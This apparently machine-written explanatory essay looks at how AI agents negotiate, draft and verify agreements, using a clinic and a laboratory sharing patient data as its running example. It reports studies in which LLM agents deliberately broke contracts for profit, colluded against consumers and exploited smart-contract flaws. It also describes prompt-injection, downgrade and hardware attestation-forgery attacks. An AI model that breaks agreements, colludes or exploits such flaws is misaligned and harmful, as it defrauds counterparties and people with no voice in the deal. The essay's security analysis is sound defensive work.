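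*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. If that is right, better models will make free-text messages safer, but agents that exchange them will always need some protection besides the model itself. Recent models resist injections much better than older ones, so the argument matters less in practice for low-stakes deals. It matters more for patient records, where one successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm.

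Message speed has little bearing on the dispute. Xing and colleagues report that NLIP delivered messages 8.4 to 9.6 times as fast as one version of A2A on two computers, and about four times as fast on a third. These figures exclude the time the language models need to read and write, so the difference would barely change how long a negotiation takes.

The choice between a restricted format and free text depends mostly on how often the parties need a term that the format lacks. Members of a research network who repeatedly negotiate access, retention and encryption will rarely need one, and they can update their common format when they do. Agents that meet online will need new terms more often, so free text is more useful to them. It is also more dangerous, because they are more likely to face a hostile counterparty. It is therefore hard to recommend either approach for every negotiation.

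Agents can combine prose and typed offers in many ways. For example, the clinic's agent could explain its reasons in prose, while only typed offers count as binding. This prevents misunderstandings about what was agreed, but it doesn't prevent manipulation, because the agent that writes the typed offers has still read the prose. The clinic would be better protected if it used two agents, one that talks and one that sees only typed offers and the clinic's policy.

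### Talking first, then fixing the format

Another compromise limits free text to the beginning. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) proposed this approach in a protocol called Agora. Agents use natural language for rare or unfamiliar requests. When they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they define its format in a protocol document, and each side then handles those messages with ordinary code. A hash, a short fingerprint of the document, lets each agent confirm that the other is using the same version.

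*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) listed Agora as still at the drafting stage in April 2025. ANP has adopted a similar idea, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that ANP agents could also choose Agora itself. In the procedure that Chang and colleagues describe, the clinic and the laboratory would go through five steps:

1. The laboratory's agent explains in natural language what it needs and proposes one or more formats.
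2. The clinic's agent accepts one, refuses, or proposes another. They continue until they agree or give up.
3. Each side has a language model write code for the agreed format.
4. The two sides agree on test data and use it to try out their programs together.
5. They exchange offers only in that format. If their needs change, they start again.

Chang and colleagues want agents to negotiate message formats to avoid both the expense of having engineers design every format and the expense and inaccuracy of having language models process every message. Negotiation takes time and depends on how well the models write code, so it makes little sense for a single short exchange. Agents can save a format and reuse it, which spreads the negotiation time over many exchanges. ANP now treats this negotiation as optional, and an agent can instead use the interface that another has published.

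The main security advantage is that the free conversation takes place before the agents propose any terms. The agent that discusses the format doesn't need to know the clinic's retention limit or have access to any records. The clinic could use one agent with no secrets to agree on the format, then a second agent to negotiate the terms. The first agent might still be manipulated, but it could reveal or concede much less.

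The clinic's agent can make concessions on the format itself. A hostile laboratory could argue for adding a notes field or leaving out the question of backups. It could claim that it supports only free text, which is the downgrade attack that Wibowo and Polyzos describe. It could also keep announcing that its needs have changed, since each announcement reopens the conversation in natural language. The clinic's minimum requirements should therefore apply to every new format, and its software should limit how often the laboratory can ask for one.

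The generated code adds another risk, because the clinic would be running a program that a language model wrote from a document the laboratory helped to draft. Tests that both sides agree on will show whether the programs work together, but a hostile laboratory has no reason to suggest a test that exposes a weakness. The clinic should add its own tests, including some with values outside the permitted range, and run the program where it can't reach patient records or change the hard limits.

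Even honest parties can interpret the same document differently. A matching hash proves that they have the same text, but the laboratory's program might treat a record as deleted once it is gone from the working folder, while the clinic's program also checks the backups. Testing both programs on a record that exists only in a backup would reveal the difference before they handled real data.

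## Writing the agreement in prose or in code, and whether agents keep it

Whatever format the clinic and the laboratory bargain in, they can write their agreement in prose, as a program, or both. A program can carry out some of the terms itself. A prose agreement can cover situations that no programmer prepared for, but it depends on the agents to keep it, and recent experiments give reason to doubt that they will.

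### What a prose agreement leaves open

Suppose the agents agree that "the laboratory will delete the data after the study". Both principals would probably sign that, but it is hard to carry out. "The data" could mean only the patients' records, or it could include the tables researchers derived from those records and any model they trained on them. The study could end with the last analysis, with publication, or when the second team has replicated the result.

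The sentence also ignores contingencies, which are events that would change what the parties should do. A journal's reviewer may ask for a new analysis on day 70, or the university may order the researchers to preserve all the evidence after somebody accuses them of fraud. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover such cases. The agents can add clauses to cover more of them, but each clause takes time to negotiate, and the agents will fail to foresee some cases.

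Prose can also include conditions that the clinic's software can't evaluate. The agents could add "unless the ethics committee needs the data to investigate a suspected error". The software has no variable for a suspected error, but a committee can decide whether there is one. A promise of "reasonable care" likewise lets the parties agree on a purpose without listing every precaution. But someone has to interpret the words later, when each side will favour the reading that suits it.

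### Cases that a contract can't tell apart

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that better drafting can't always close the gaps in a contract. The paper treats a contract's language as a way of sorting possible situations into groups. A contract that can't distinguish two situations has to apply the same rule to both, so if the best action differs between them, the rule will be wrong in at least one.

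For example, the laboratory might want its researchers' logins to stay open for another month. This is fairly safe if their laptops are secure and dangerous if they are infected. The laboratory knows which is true, but the clinic can't find out. With invented scores, the extra month has these effects:

| Laptops | Laboratory | Clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Infected | +2 | −4 | −2 |

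If both cases are equally likely, always extending the logins yields an average total of −0.5 and never extending them yields 0. Extending them only when the laptops are secure would yield 0.5, but the contract can't state that rule in a form the clinic could enforce. Charging a fee doesn't help either, because the laboratory gains 2 points in both cases and so would pay the fee in both or in neither.

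Huang and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, self-interested agents fall short of the highest total payoff whatever fines, bonuses or restrictions the contract contains. They propose an agent that maximises its own payoff plus *λ* times everybody's total payoff. If the laboratory used such an agent, the extra month with infected laptops would be worth 2 − 2*λ* to it, so it would refuse the month once *λ* exceeded 1. It would still accept the month if the laptops were secure.

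The theorem doesn't apply if the contract can take every relevant fact into account, so the clinic might do better to find a way to inspect the laptops. Huang and colleagues also point out that selfish agents can exploit cooperative ones unless there is some way to certify which agents are cooperative. The laboratory also may not want an agent that gives so much weight to the clinic's interests. In the meantime, the clinic can choose the cautious rule of never extending the logins.

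Hidden effort causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, two firms develop software together, and a contract can stop either firm from contributing nothing but can't stop it from working half-heartedly. Likewise, the laboratory could delete its working folder, as the contract requires, without looking very hard for other copies. When Huang and colleagues had language models write contracts for such games, the results were better than with no contract but well short of those possible with the best contract.

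### A test of drafting and compliance

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, examined both how well agents draft a prose contract and whether they keep it. In the main scenario of their test suite, ContractSim, one agent acts for a customer who wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and the other acts for a caterer. Each game has two stages:

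1. The agents negotiate in natural language for up to 50 rounds. They have to state prices, deliveries and payments, and they may add other terms.
2. They carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer cooks in even ones. Ingredient prices may change, orders may arrive short and stock may spoil, and only the caterer sees any of this. The agents can't renegotiate, and nobody enforces the contract.

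To score a contract, a language model translates the prose into a constraint on what the two agents do together. A pair of strategies complies if it has at least a 95% chance of satisfying the terms, which allows for some bad luck. Under this definition, a contract can be incomplete because it permits several courses of action without specifying which one to take, or because it requires something impossible, such as making pizzas in a week when no mozzarella was delivered.

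Sajja and colleagues calculated three strategies to compare the models with:

- A rational complier earns as much as it can within the contract, assuming that the other side also complies.
- A rational exploiter ignores the contract and does whatever pays best against a complier. In this game, an exploiting caterer collects the payments and never cooks.
- A rational conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops.

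The value of a contract is what each side would earn on average if both were conditional compliers. As a conditional complier, the clinic would leave the logins open as long as the researchers kept to the agreed records, and close them after the first forbidden query.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings of customer and caterer, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. When prices and supplies didn't vary randomly, their contracts came close to the best achievable. All 9 pairings produced contracts that left both sides better off than no deal in the four easier environments, but only 7 did in one of the two highly uncertain environments, and only 3 did in the other, where the customer valued the food less.

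Overall, agents accepted a contract that made them worse off 15.1% of the time. The task was feasible, since a simple formula could reach mutually beneficial contracts even under high uncertainty and without access to the other side's private information. The formula opened with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached.

The agents also made little use of the flexibility of prose. None of the contracts contained clauses such as one letting the caterer deliver pasta when tomatoes run short, or one saying that the customer pays less after a late delivery. The agents added such clauses when prompted, but the contracts became hardly any more complete or easier to satisfy. A clinic that chooses prose for its flexibility should therefore ask its agent specifically about withdrawn consent, reviewers' requests and similar events, and have somebody read the resulting clauses.

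### Breaking the agreement for profit

For the second stage, Sajja and colleagues used 180 prepared contracts, so that bad drafting would not affect the results. They paired each model with the calculated strategies. Against a conditional complier, which never cheats first, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. The table shows the results for models acting as the caterer.

| Caterer | Average profit | Broke the contract first |
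|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $53.9 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $40.7 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $54.7 | 28.9% |
| Conditional complier | $49.0 | 2.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90%, as the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, and ended with $366 in money and food, compared with $344 for the conditional complier.

Difficult contracts don't explain these breaches, since the models broke contracts about as consistently when an honest agent had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' as deliberate. One Claude Opus 5 caterer made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped because it would have lost money by continuing.

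The agents protected themselves fairly well against a partner that cheated from the start. They nearly always stopped cooperating, but not always promptly. As the caterer, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on average before it stopped, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

The prompts told the agents to maximise their utility, and the game had no courts, reputations or future dealings, so a signature did little to bind them. An agent that withheld the last payment was doing what its principal had asked for. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if its principal wanted it to be honest. They are more relevant to a laboratory that tells its agent to get as much research value as possible and doesn't mention promises.

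Deletion is like the customer's last payment because it falls due after the laboratory has its results. The clinic could withhold something the laboratory still needs, such as permission to publish, until the clinic is satisfied about the deletion. That would give the laboratory a reason to cooperate at the end, but the clinic would still have to verify the deletion.

### When instructions help

Sajja and colleagues then reran the games with an extra passage in the prompts, telling agents either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again. This lowered the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both passages, customers earned roughly what a conditional complier would, so most of their earlier advantage had come from cheating. Caterers earned substantially less than a conditional complier, which suggests that they kept their contracts inefficiently.

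Even the prospect of future dealings was only text in a prompt. The clinic can include such text in its own agent's prompt but can't read the laboratory's prompt, and a laboratory that profits from breaches has a reason to leave the text out.

A written rule had no reliable effect on collusion in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two agents ran rival firms that each made two products, and chose every round how much of each to produce. Larger quantities lower the price, so both firms can earn more if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers ran 90 games under each of three regimes, using models including GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

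Without rules, half of the games ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the prompts did not reliably reduce it. In the third regime, a program checked the published quantities and applied a public scale of penalties, from a warning to a fine to suspension, with ways for a firm to regain good standing. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

For such penalties to deter a selfish agent, it is enough that

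*p* × *S* ≥ the gain from breaking the rule,

where *p* is the probability that a breach leads to a penalty and *S* is the cost of the penalty. If the laboratory gains 10 points by keeping a copy and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to cost it at least 200 points. The program in the collusion study had an easy task because the firms' quantities were public. The clinic can't observe the laboratory's copies, so it would need a much larger penalty or a better way to detect them.

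The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why instructions worked in one and failed in the other. A customer that withholds a payment knows it is breaking the contract, whereas two firms can divide a market through a series of production decisions that each look sensible. Cheating in ContractSim also harms the partner, who may retaliate, while collusion benefits both agents and harms consumers, who have no agent in the game. ContractSim also used newer and mostly larger models, which may follow instructions better. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it is hard to say which matters most.

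For the clinic, an instruction to close all sessions by day 60 resembles the ContractSim rule, because the agent can tell when it is breaking the instruction. "Use the records only for this study" is closer to the ban on collusion, because the researchers could depart from it gradually by adding one related question after another. The clinic's agent might tolerate this if both principals benefited, and the patients, like the consumers, would not be there to object.

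### Prose and code in the same game

The penalties against collusion worked because a program applied them, and a program can also carry out the agreement itself. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) directly compares agreements written in prose with agreements written in code. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, and each step requires them to give up a chip of the same colour as the square. Each player starts with chips mainly of one colour, so on some boards neither can finish without the other's help. A player can promise to supply a chip for a partner's later step and then break the promise.

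In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract about who would pay for which squares. In the code version, a language model turned their conversation into a list of squares and payers. Once both players approved the list, the game made the payments automatically. In the prose version, the game kept the conversation as it was, and a judge model decided at each step whether the agreement covered that step. The table shows how often both players finished on boards where each needed the other.

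| Contract | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| Code | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Prose | 46% |

Players did worse with a prose contract than with no contract at all, even though the game enforced prose contracts as well as code ones. Both kinds covered about 2.6 of the 4 squares the players needed, so the players still had to help each other in ways they had not agreed on. They offered such help only 1.4 times per game with a prose contract, compared with 3.0 times with code. When they turned down a trade, they nearly always reasoned that the contract already gave them what they needed. Listing the squares in code may make it easier to see that two are missing.

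Two agents that have had a long, friendly discussion of deletion may similarly assume they have settled it. A program that lists the agreed terms, with blanks for the ones still open, might prevent this even if the final agreement is in prose.

The experiment used older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each played against a copy of itself. Its boards also favour contracts written in code, because nothing unexpected happens on them. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome.

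Automatic payments also did well in *CoopEval* (2026), which tests whether agents cooperate in games where each can gain by exploiting the others. Players propose and vote on contracts that attach a payment to each possible action, such as a fine of 6 points shared among the other players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that agents scored 0.801 with these contracts, 0.695 when they could let a mediator move for them, 0.587 when they played repeatedly with the same partners, and 0.072 with none of these mechanisms. A score close to 0 means that nearly everyone defects. In these games the software detects every action, so a player can't avoid the fine by hiding what it did.

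### Pact: one program for both sides

In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) are developing a programming language to help agents decide whether the other side has a reason to keep an agreement, which a list of payments doesn't help them do. They argue that agreements in natural language are ambiguous and unenforceable, so agents need to negotiate a formal object they can analyse.

Pact builds on choreographic programming, in which one program describes an exchange between several parties and a compiler derives each party's part from it. Every message one party sends matches one that another expects, so if they all run their parts, they can't get stuck waiting for each other. In the standard example, a buyer sends a book title, the seller replies with a price, and the buyer purchases the book if the price is below a set budget.

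An ordinary choreography fixes how the seller sets the price and when the buyer accepts, but self-interested agents may not follow those rules. Pact therefore adds three things:

1. Choices. The seller may choose any price, and the buyer may accept or refuse it.
2. Values. The buyer declares that the quality of the book matters to it, but not how much, since a sensible agent wouldn't reveal that honestly. A buyer that declared nothing might receive proposals in which it pays and gets no book.
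3. Facts about the world. Neither side chooses the quality of the book, so the program leaves it open and each side fills in its own beliefs, called priors.

With these additions, the program describes a complete game, which a solver can analyse by having each side simulate the other. The buyer imagines a seller who knows the quality and picks a price, while the seller imagines a buyer who infers the quality from the price alone. Each imagined party can also imagine the other, to a chosen depth.

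For instance, suppose 60% of the books are good, and the buyer believes that sellers ask a high price for 80% of good books and 20% of bad ones. A high price then raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the book is good from 60% to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%. A seller who foresees this will ask a high price for every book. The price then carries no information, and a buyer who realises this returns to the 60% estimate. In Gopinathan and colleagues' test, the simplest buyer trusted high prices too much, and buyers that reasoned more deeply trusted them less.

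The clinic could replace the book's quality with the laboratory's actual security, and the price with the laboratory's description of that security. The solver could then estimate whether a careless laboratory would gain by giving the same description as a careful one. The answer would depend on the clinic's guesses about how many laboratories are careless and what they want, and those guesses may be little better than a language model's.

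Gopinathan and colleagues presented the work at a workshop, with the bookshop as their worked example, and call it preliminary. They have not yet defined the language's meaning formally, proved that the solver's models match the programs, or automated the check of whether honesty is each side's best strategy. Pact also doesn't force anyone to comply, so a dishonest laboratory can run a different program from the one it agreed to.

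### Whether code removes the need for trust

A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that a blockchain executes automatically. A blockchain is a shared ledger with copies on many computers, so neither party can alter or stop the program on its own. Marro worked on smart contracts for ARIA with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa, who also contributed to *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. Their agents negotiate an agreement, write it as code and deploy it on a blockchain. Marro says the resulting enforcement "cannot be undermined", and hopes to extend the approach from two agents to a thousand. His account for ARIA includes no figures on how often the agents succeeded or how good their contracts were.

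*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and argues that agents using smart contracts don't need to trust each other, only the code and the blockchain. In its example, an agent buying a computation deposits the money in the contract, the seller submits a cryptographic proof that the work is complete, and the contract checks the proof and releases the payment. The argument holds for this example because the contract can check the result itself.

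It doesn't hold for deletion. Suppose the laboratory deposits £10,000. On day 60, the contract will return the money if the laboratory has deleted its copies, and otherwise give it to the clinic. The program can't inspect the laboratory's disks, so somebody has to report what happened, and either side could lie to get the money. They could appoint an auditor, but both would have to trust the auditor, who might miss a hidden copy.

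Programs are much better at enforcing limits on things they can measure. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe agreements that cap how much text an agent may process, how many calls it may make to other software and how long it may run. The agreement ends automatically when the agent reaches a limit. They cite a case in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The clinic could likewise limit the researchers' queries and close their logins on day 60. It wouldn't need a blockchain, because it controls the machines.

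In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out that a smart contract binds only what happens on the blockchain. They propose a program that holds sensitive items and lets an agent use them only after the agent proves that its action complies with the contract. In their example, a travel agent can send a client's passport only to the consulate, even if an injected message gives another address. But the program can't control what the consulate then does with the passport.

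Their design also allows terms that no formula can capture. The parties can appoint an expert in advance and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. The expert could be a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and it could decide, for example, whether the ethics committee needs the data. This would give a formal contract some of the flexibility of prose, but the laboratory could try to influence the verdict through the evidence it submits.

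### Errors in the code

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong. A program might count 60 days from the signature when both sides meant 60 days from the first login. It would close the logins early, and the laboratory couldn't argue with it. A human administrator would probably notice the mistake and ask about it.

Language models make such errors when they translate legal prose into code. In *Light and Shadows of Smart Contract Development with LLMs*, Napoli, Romani and colleagues had them generate smart contracts from agreements that included mortgage notes and property sales. The models often wrote code with correct syntax, but even the best did significantly worse on complicated agreements. The researchers found serious security flaws across all the generated contracts. Newer models may do better, but principals who can't read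 code would still have trouble checking the result.

An outsider can also exploit a flaw that neither party noticed. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined, in simulation, 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known weaknesses. Each model found two new flaws and wrote attacks worth $3,694 in total, barely more than the $3,476 cost of GPT-5's search. Models have become stronger and cheaper since then, so such searches are probably more profitable now. The same models can look for flaws before the parties sign, and the clinic should use its own model for this rather than rely on the laboratory's.

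A prose agreement between agents can have legal force. Hoffman (2026), a contracts scholar, notes that 49 American state legislatures have accepted contracts formed by electronic agents. *The Agent Economy* justifies smart contracts partly by arguing that nobody can sue an agent, but the clinic could sue the laboratory. However, a court takes much longer than a program and can't make a leaked record private again.

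The parties can also combine prose and code. A Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, links legal prose to machine-readable data. In Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*, two companies report that two incorporated AI agents negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract. The clinic and the laboratory could write the terms for logins, encryption and payments in code and keep the study's purpose, the exceptions and the liability in prose.

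They would also have to decide in advance which version prevails if the two conflict. If the code prevails, a translation error becomes part of the deal. If the prose prevails, the program may already have released a deposit or opened access to records by the time anyone settles the dispute. The deposit can be paid back, so the clinic could let the program handle payments by itself but require a person's approval before it grants new access to patient data.

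## Checking what the other side actually did

The clinic's software can close the researchers' logins by itself on day 60. Other terms depend on machines and people outside the clinic's control, so the clinic needs evidence that the laboratory kept them, and the laboratory has similar questions about the clinic. The evidence available depends on what a term covers.

| Term | What the other side wants to know | Possible evidence |
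|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's server, which receives the results, runs only the agreed program | Which code is running | Attestation |
| The clinic's extract includes every eligible patient | Whether a computation was correct | A mathematical proof |
| Researchers query only the agreed fields | Which actions they took | Signed logs |
| The laboratory keeps no copy after the deadline | Whether something did not happen | Audits and deposits, which give partial assurance |

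The clinic can check compliance with a few terms without evidence from the other side. Its computer is one end of every connection, so its software can detect which cipher a session uses and refuse the old one.

### Which code is running

The laboratory could run its analysis program in a trusted execution environment, where even its own operating system can't read the program's memory, and use attestation to show the clinic that it has done so:

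1. The two sides agree on a program, and each computes its hash.
2. The laboratory's server loads the program into sealed memory, and the processor computes the hash of what it loaded.
3. The clinic sends a fresh random number, so that the laboratory can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report with the hash, the random number and its own security version. The signing key derives from a secret inside the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer links the key to a genuine chip.
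5. The clinic checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with its own. If everything matches, it sends the results in a form that only the sealed program can decrypt.

The laboratory chose the program, so this respects its limit on foreign software. A matching hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it's safe, so the clinic still has to read the program or trust somebody who has. If the program contains a language model, the hash can cover the model's weights and prompt. The clinic then knows which model is running and with what instructions, but not how it will respond to an unusual message.

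The clinic has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged attestations with equipment that cost under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always look the same when encrypted. When the processor signs a report, it looks up table entries that depend on a secret number. The attackers learned what each entry looked like when encrypted, watched which ones the processor used, and worked out the secret number, which gave them the signing key.

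With that key, they could sign a report for any program on any computer, without using sealed memory. They took the key from a machine that had Intel's full up-to-date status. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes three minutes. A laboratory that owns the server can easily meet both conditions.

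Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Guarding the building doesn't stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

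One response is to check who looks after the machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation such as a data centre sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The clinic first checks the ordinary attestation, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. An attacker who has stolen a key from a processor at home can't pass it off as the data centre's, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different processor. On Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. This added 36% to the verification time when ordinary verification ran on the same computer, but only 4.5% when a remote service handled it. These times don't include checking what an agent does on the machine.

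A certificate from the laboratory for its own server would not help the clinic, because the laboratory is the party that might open the server's case. A data centre that neither side controls would be better, but only results could go there, because the clinic's hard limit keeps the records on its own machines.

### Whether a computation was correct

A proof can show that a result is right whatever machine produced it. For example, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Anyone can confirm that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of that equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger. Anyone given the multipliers 4 and −5 can therefore verify the answer without knowing how the other side found them.

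In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to supply such multipliers along with its answers. A short, hand-coded verifier accepts or rejects each proof. In their general scheme, the verifier may also send the model queries over several rounds. For every input, it rejects wrong answers with high probability, even if the other side knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. In the divisor experiment, it always rejects them.

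A model trained only on answers got 99.8% of the divisors right but proved none of them. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs gave a correct answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time. Further training with a reward for each accepted proof raised this to 78.3%, and examples that included intermediate steps raised it to 96.0%. When such a model fails, its proof is rejected, so the user knows about the failure.

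This approach needs a separate model for each task and, more importantly, only works for tasks where someone can write a verifier. A program can check whether a draft policy respects the clinic's hard limits, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an agent negotiated in good faith.

The multipliers reveal nothing sensitive, but a proof about patient records might. The clinic would therefore need a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the statement is true. In a classic example with small numbers, the laboratory wants to show that it knows a secret key *x* = 7. It has published 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23. Later calculations with powers of 2 also keep only the remainder after division by 23.

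1. The laboratory picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The clinic replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The laboratory calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. The clinic checks that 2^3 equals 16 × 13^3. Both sides of the equation come to 8.

The random 4 hides the key in the laboratory's answer. Someone who didn't know the key could prepare for one challenge but not for all of them. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a lucky guess becomes practically impossible.

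Other systems extend the idea to whole programs by turning each step into an equation and proving that hidden values satisfy all the equations. The clinic could publish a hash of its database when the study begins and later prove that the extract contains every record that meets the study's criteria. The laboratory would know, without seeing the rest of the database, that nobody had left out inconvenient patients.

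Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software, but not each other's hardware. Many practical systems give a weaker guarantee than the divisor proof because they are reliable only against a prover with limited computing power. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls these "arguments". A proof also can't show that the clinic's database was accurate when the clinic published the hash. The main drawback is that the prover usually needs far more computing time for the proof than for the calculation. That may be acceptable for selecting some records, but it is a serious obstacle for a large language model, because each answer takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps.

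### Which actions somebody took

Researchers who log in to the clinic's machines leave a trail there, and the two sides can make it hard to falsify:

1. The laboratory's software signs each query, so the laboratory can't later deny having sent it.
2. The clinic's software records the query and the answer, and adds a hash of the previous entry.
3. Every evening, the clinic signs the latest hash and sends it to the laboratory.

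If the clinic changes an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. The last hash then no longer matches the one the laboratory holds. The clinic also can't invent a forbidden query, because it can't produce the laboratory's signature.

Keeping the log takes little computing, as each entry needs only a hash and a signature or two. Reviewing it takes more work. A program can flag a query for a forbidden field, but someone has to judge whether twenty permitted queries add up to a different study. The log is also sensitive, since it may show which patients the researchers looked at.

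A signed log proves that nobody has altered its entries, but it may still be incomplete. The clinic can rely on a log from its own machines, because all queries have to pass through them. A log that the laboratory keeps of its own servers is much weaker evidence, because an employee who copies a file to a private disk won't record it.

An independent auditor can look for what the log omits. Suppose a laboratory has 40 computers, one of which holds a forbidden copy, and the auditor searches eight at random. The auditor has a 20% chance of finding the copy. That chance falls to zero if the laboratory learns in advance which eight will be searched and moves the copy elsewhere, or if the copy is on a computer the laboratory didn't disclose. Both sides have to trust the auditor's honesty and skill, and the audit will probably cost more than any other method described so far because people have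 to do it.

### Deposits and challenges

A 20% chance of discovery can be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is large. As with the penalties against collusion, the probability of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain. If a laboratory would gain 10 points from keeping a copy, the penalty has to be above 10 / 0.2 = 50 points.

This assumes that a laboratory keeps its gain even when it is caught. If it loses the gain too, a penalty above 40 is enough, because the laboratory has an 80% chance of gaining 10 points (worth 8 on average) and a 20% chance of incurring the penalty. An honest laboratory also has to consider mistakes. If auditors wrongly report a breach in 2% of cases, it loses an average of 1.2 points when the penalty is 60, and it may ask for something in return.

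The laboratory could pay the penalty in advance as a deposit, so that the clinic doesn't have to collect it later. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol in which anyone can win such a deposit by exposing an error:

1. The clinic publishes a task and its rules. The laboratory puts down a deposit, does the work and publishes the result with supporting evidence.
2. For a fixed period, anyone may challenge the result by putting down a deposit of their own and presenting evidence against it.
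3. One or more verifiers, who also have deposits at risk, decide who is right.
4. Anyone may challenge that decision in turn, which brings in new verifiers. The process ends when a result or decision gets through a challenge period unopposed. The losing side forfeits its deposit.

Shi and Joo require the deposit to be larger than *F* / *P*, where *F* is the cost of making a challenge and *P* is the estimated probability that the result is wrong. This makes challenges profitable, but it doesn't ensure that cheating is unprofitable, because the formula leaves out the cheater's gain. If a challenge costs half a point and one result in ten is wrong, any deposit above 5 points meets the condition. A laboratory that gained 10 points from a copy would still profit after forfeiting a 6-point deposit, even if it were certain to be caught, so the deposit must also be large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

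Challengers also have less incentive to investigate when fewer results are wrong. If only one result in a thousand is wrong, the same formula requires a deposit of more than 500 points. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate even when they don't expect to profit. The clinic would have to choose its challengers anyway, since it can't publish patient records for strangers to check.

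Shi and Joo expect their protocol to work better as language models improve, because errors will become easier to find. This seems right for a faulty analysis or a bug in a program, which a challenger can study at leisure. But even a more intelligent challenger can't inspect a disk in a drawer. Shi and Joo themselves limit the protocol to tasks where somebody can demonstrate an error with reasonable effort.

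### Reading each other's code

Audits and deposits deal with a breach after it happens. If agents could read each other's code, they might rule one out beforehand. Suppose the clinic and the laboratory will work together only once, and each can keep the agreement or break it. The clinic could break it by supplying a poor extract, and the laboratory could break it by keeping a copy. The table gives the clinic's points first.

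| | Laboratory keeps the agreement | Laboratory breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic keeps the agreement | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Clinic breaks it | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other side does, so they end up with 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have had if both had kept it.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets the players submit programs that can read each other's code before they act. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both sides cooperate and get 3 points. If the laboratory submits anything else, the clinic's program defects and the laboratory gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching to another program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

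Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. Many deals qualify, so the agents would still have to negotiate which one to write into their programs.

The comparison fails easily, because one extra space in the laboratory's program would make the clinic's program defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a search for proofs about how the other program will behave. Programs that use this method can cooperate without being identical, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

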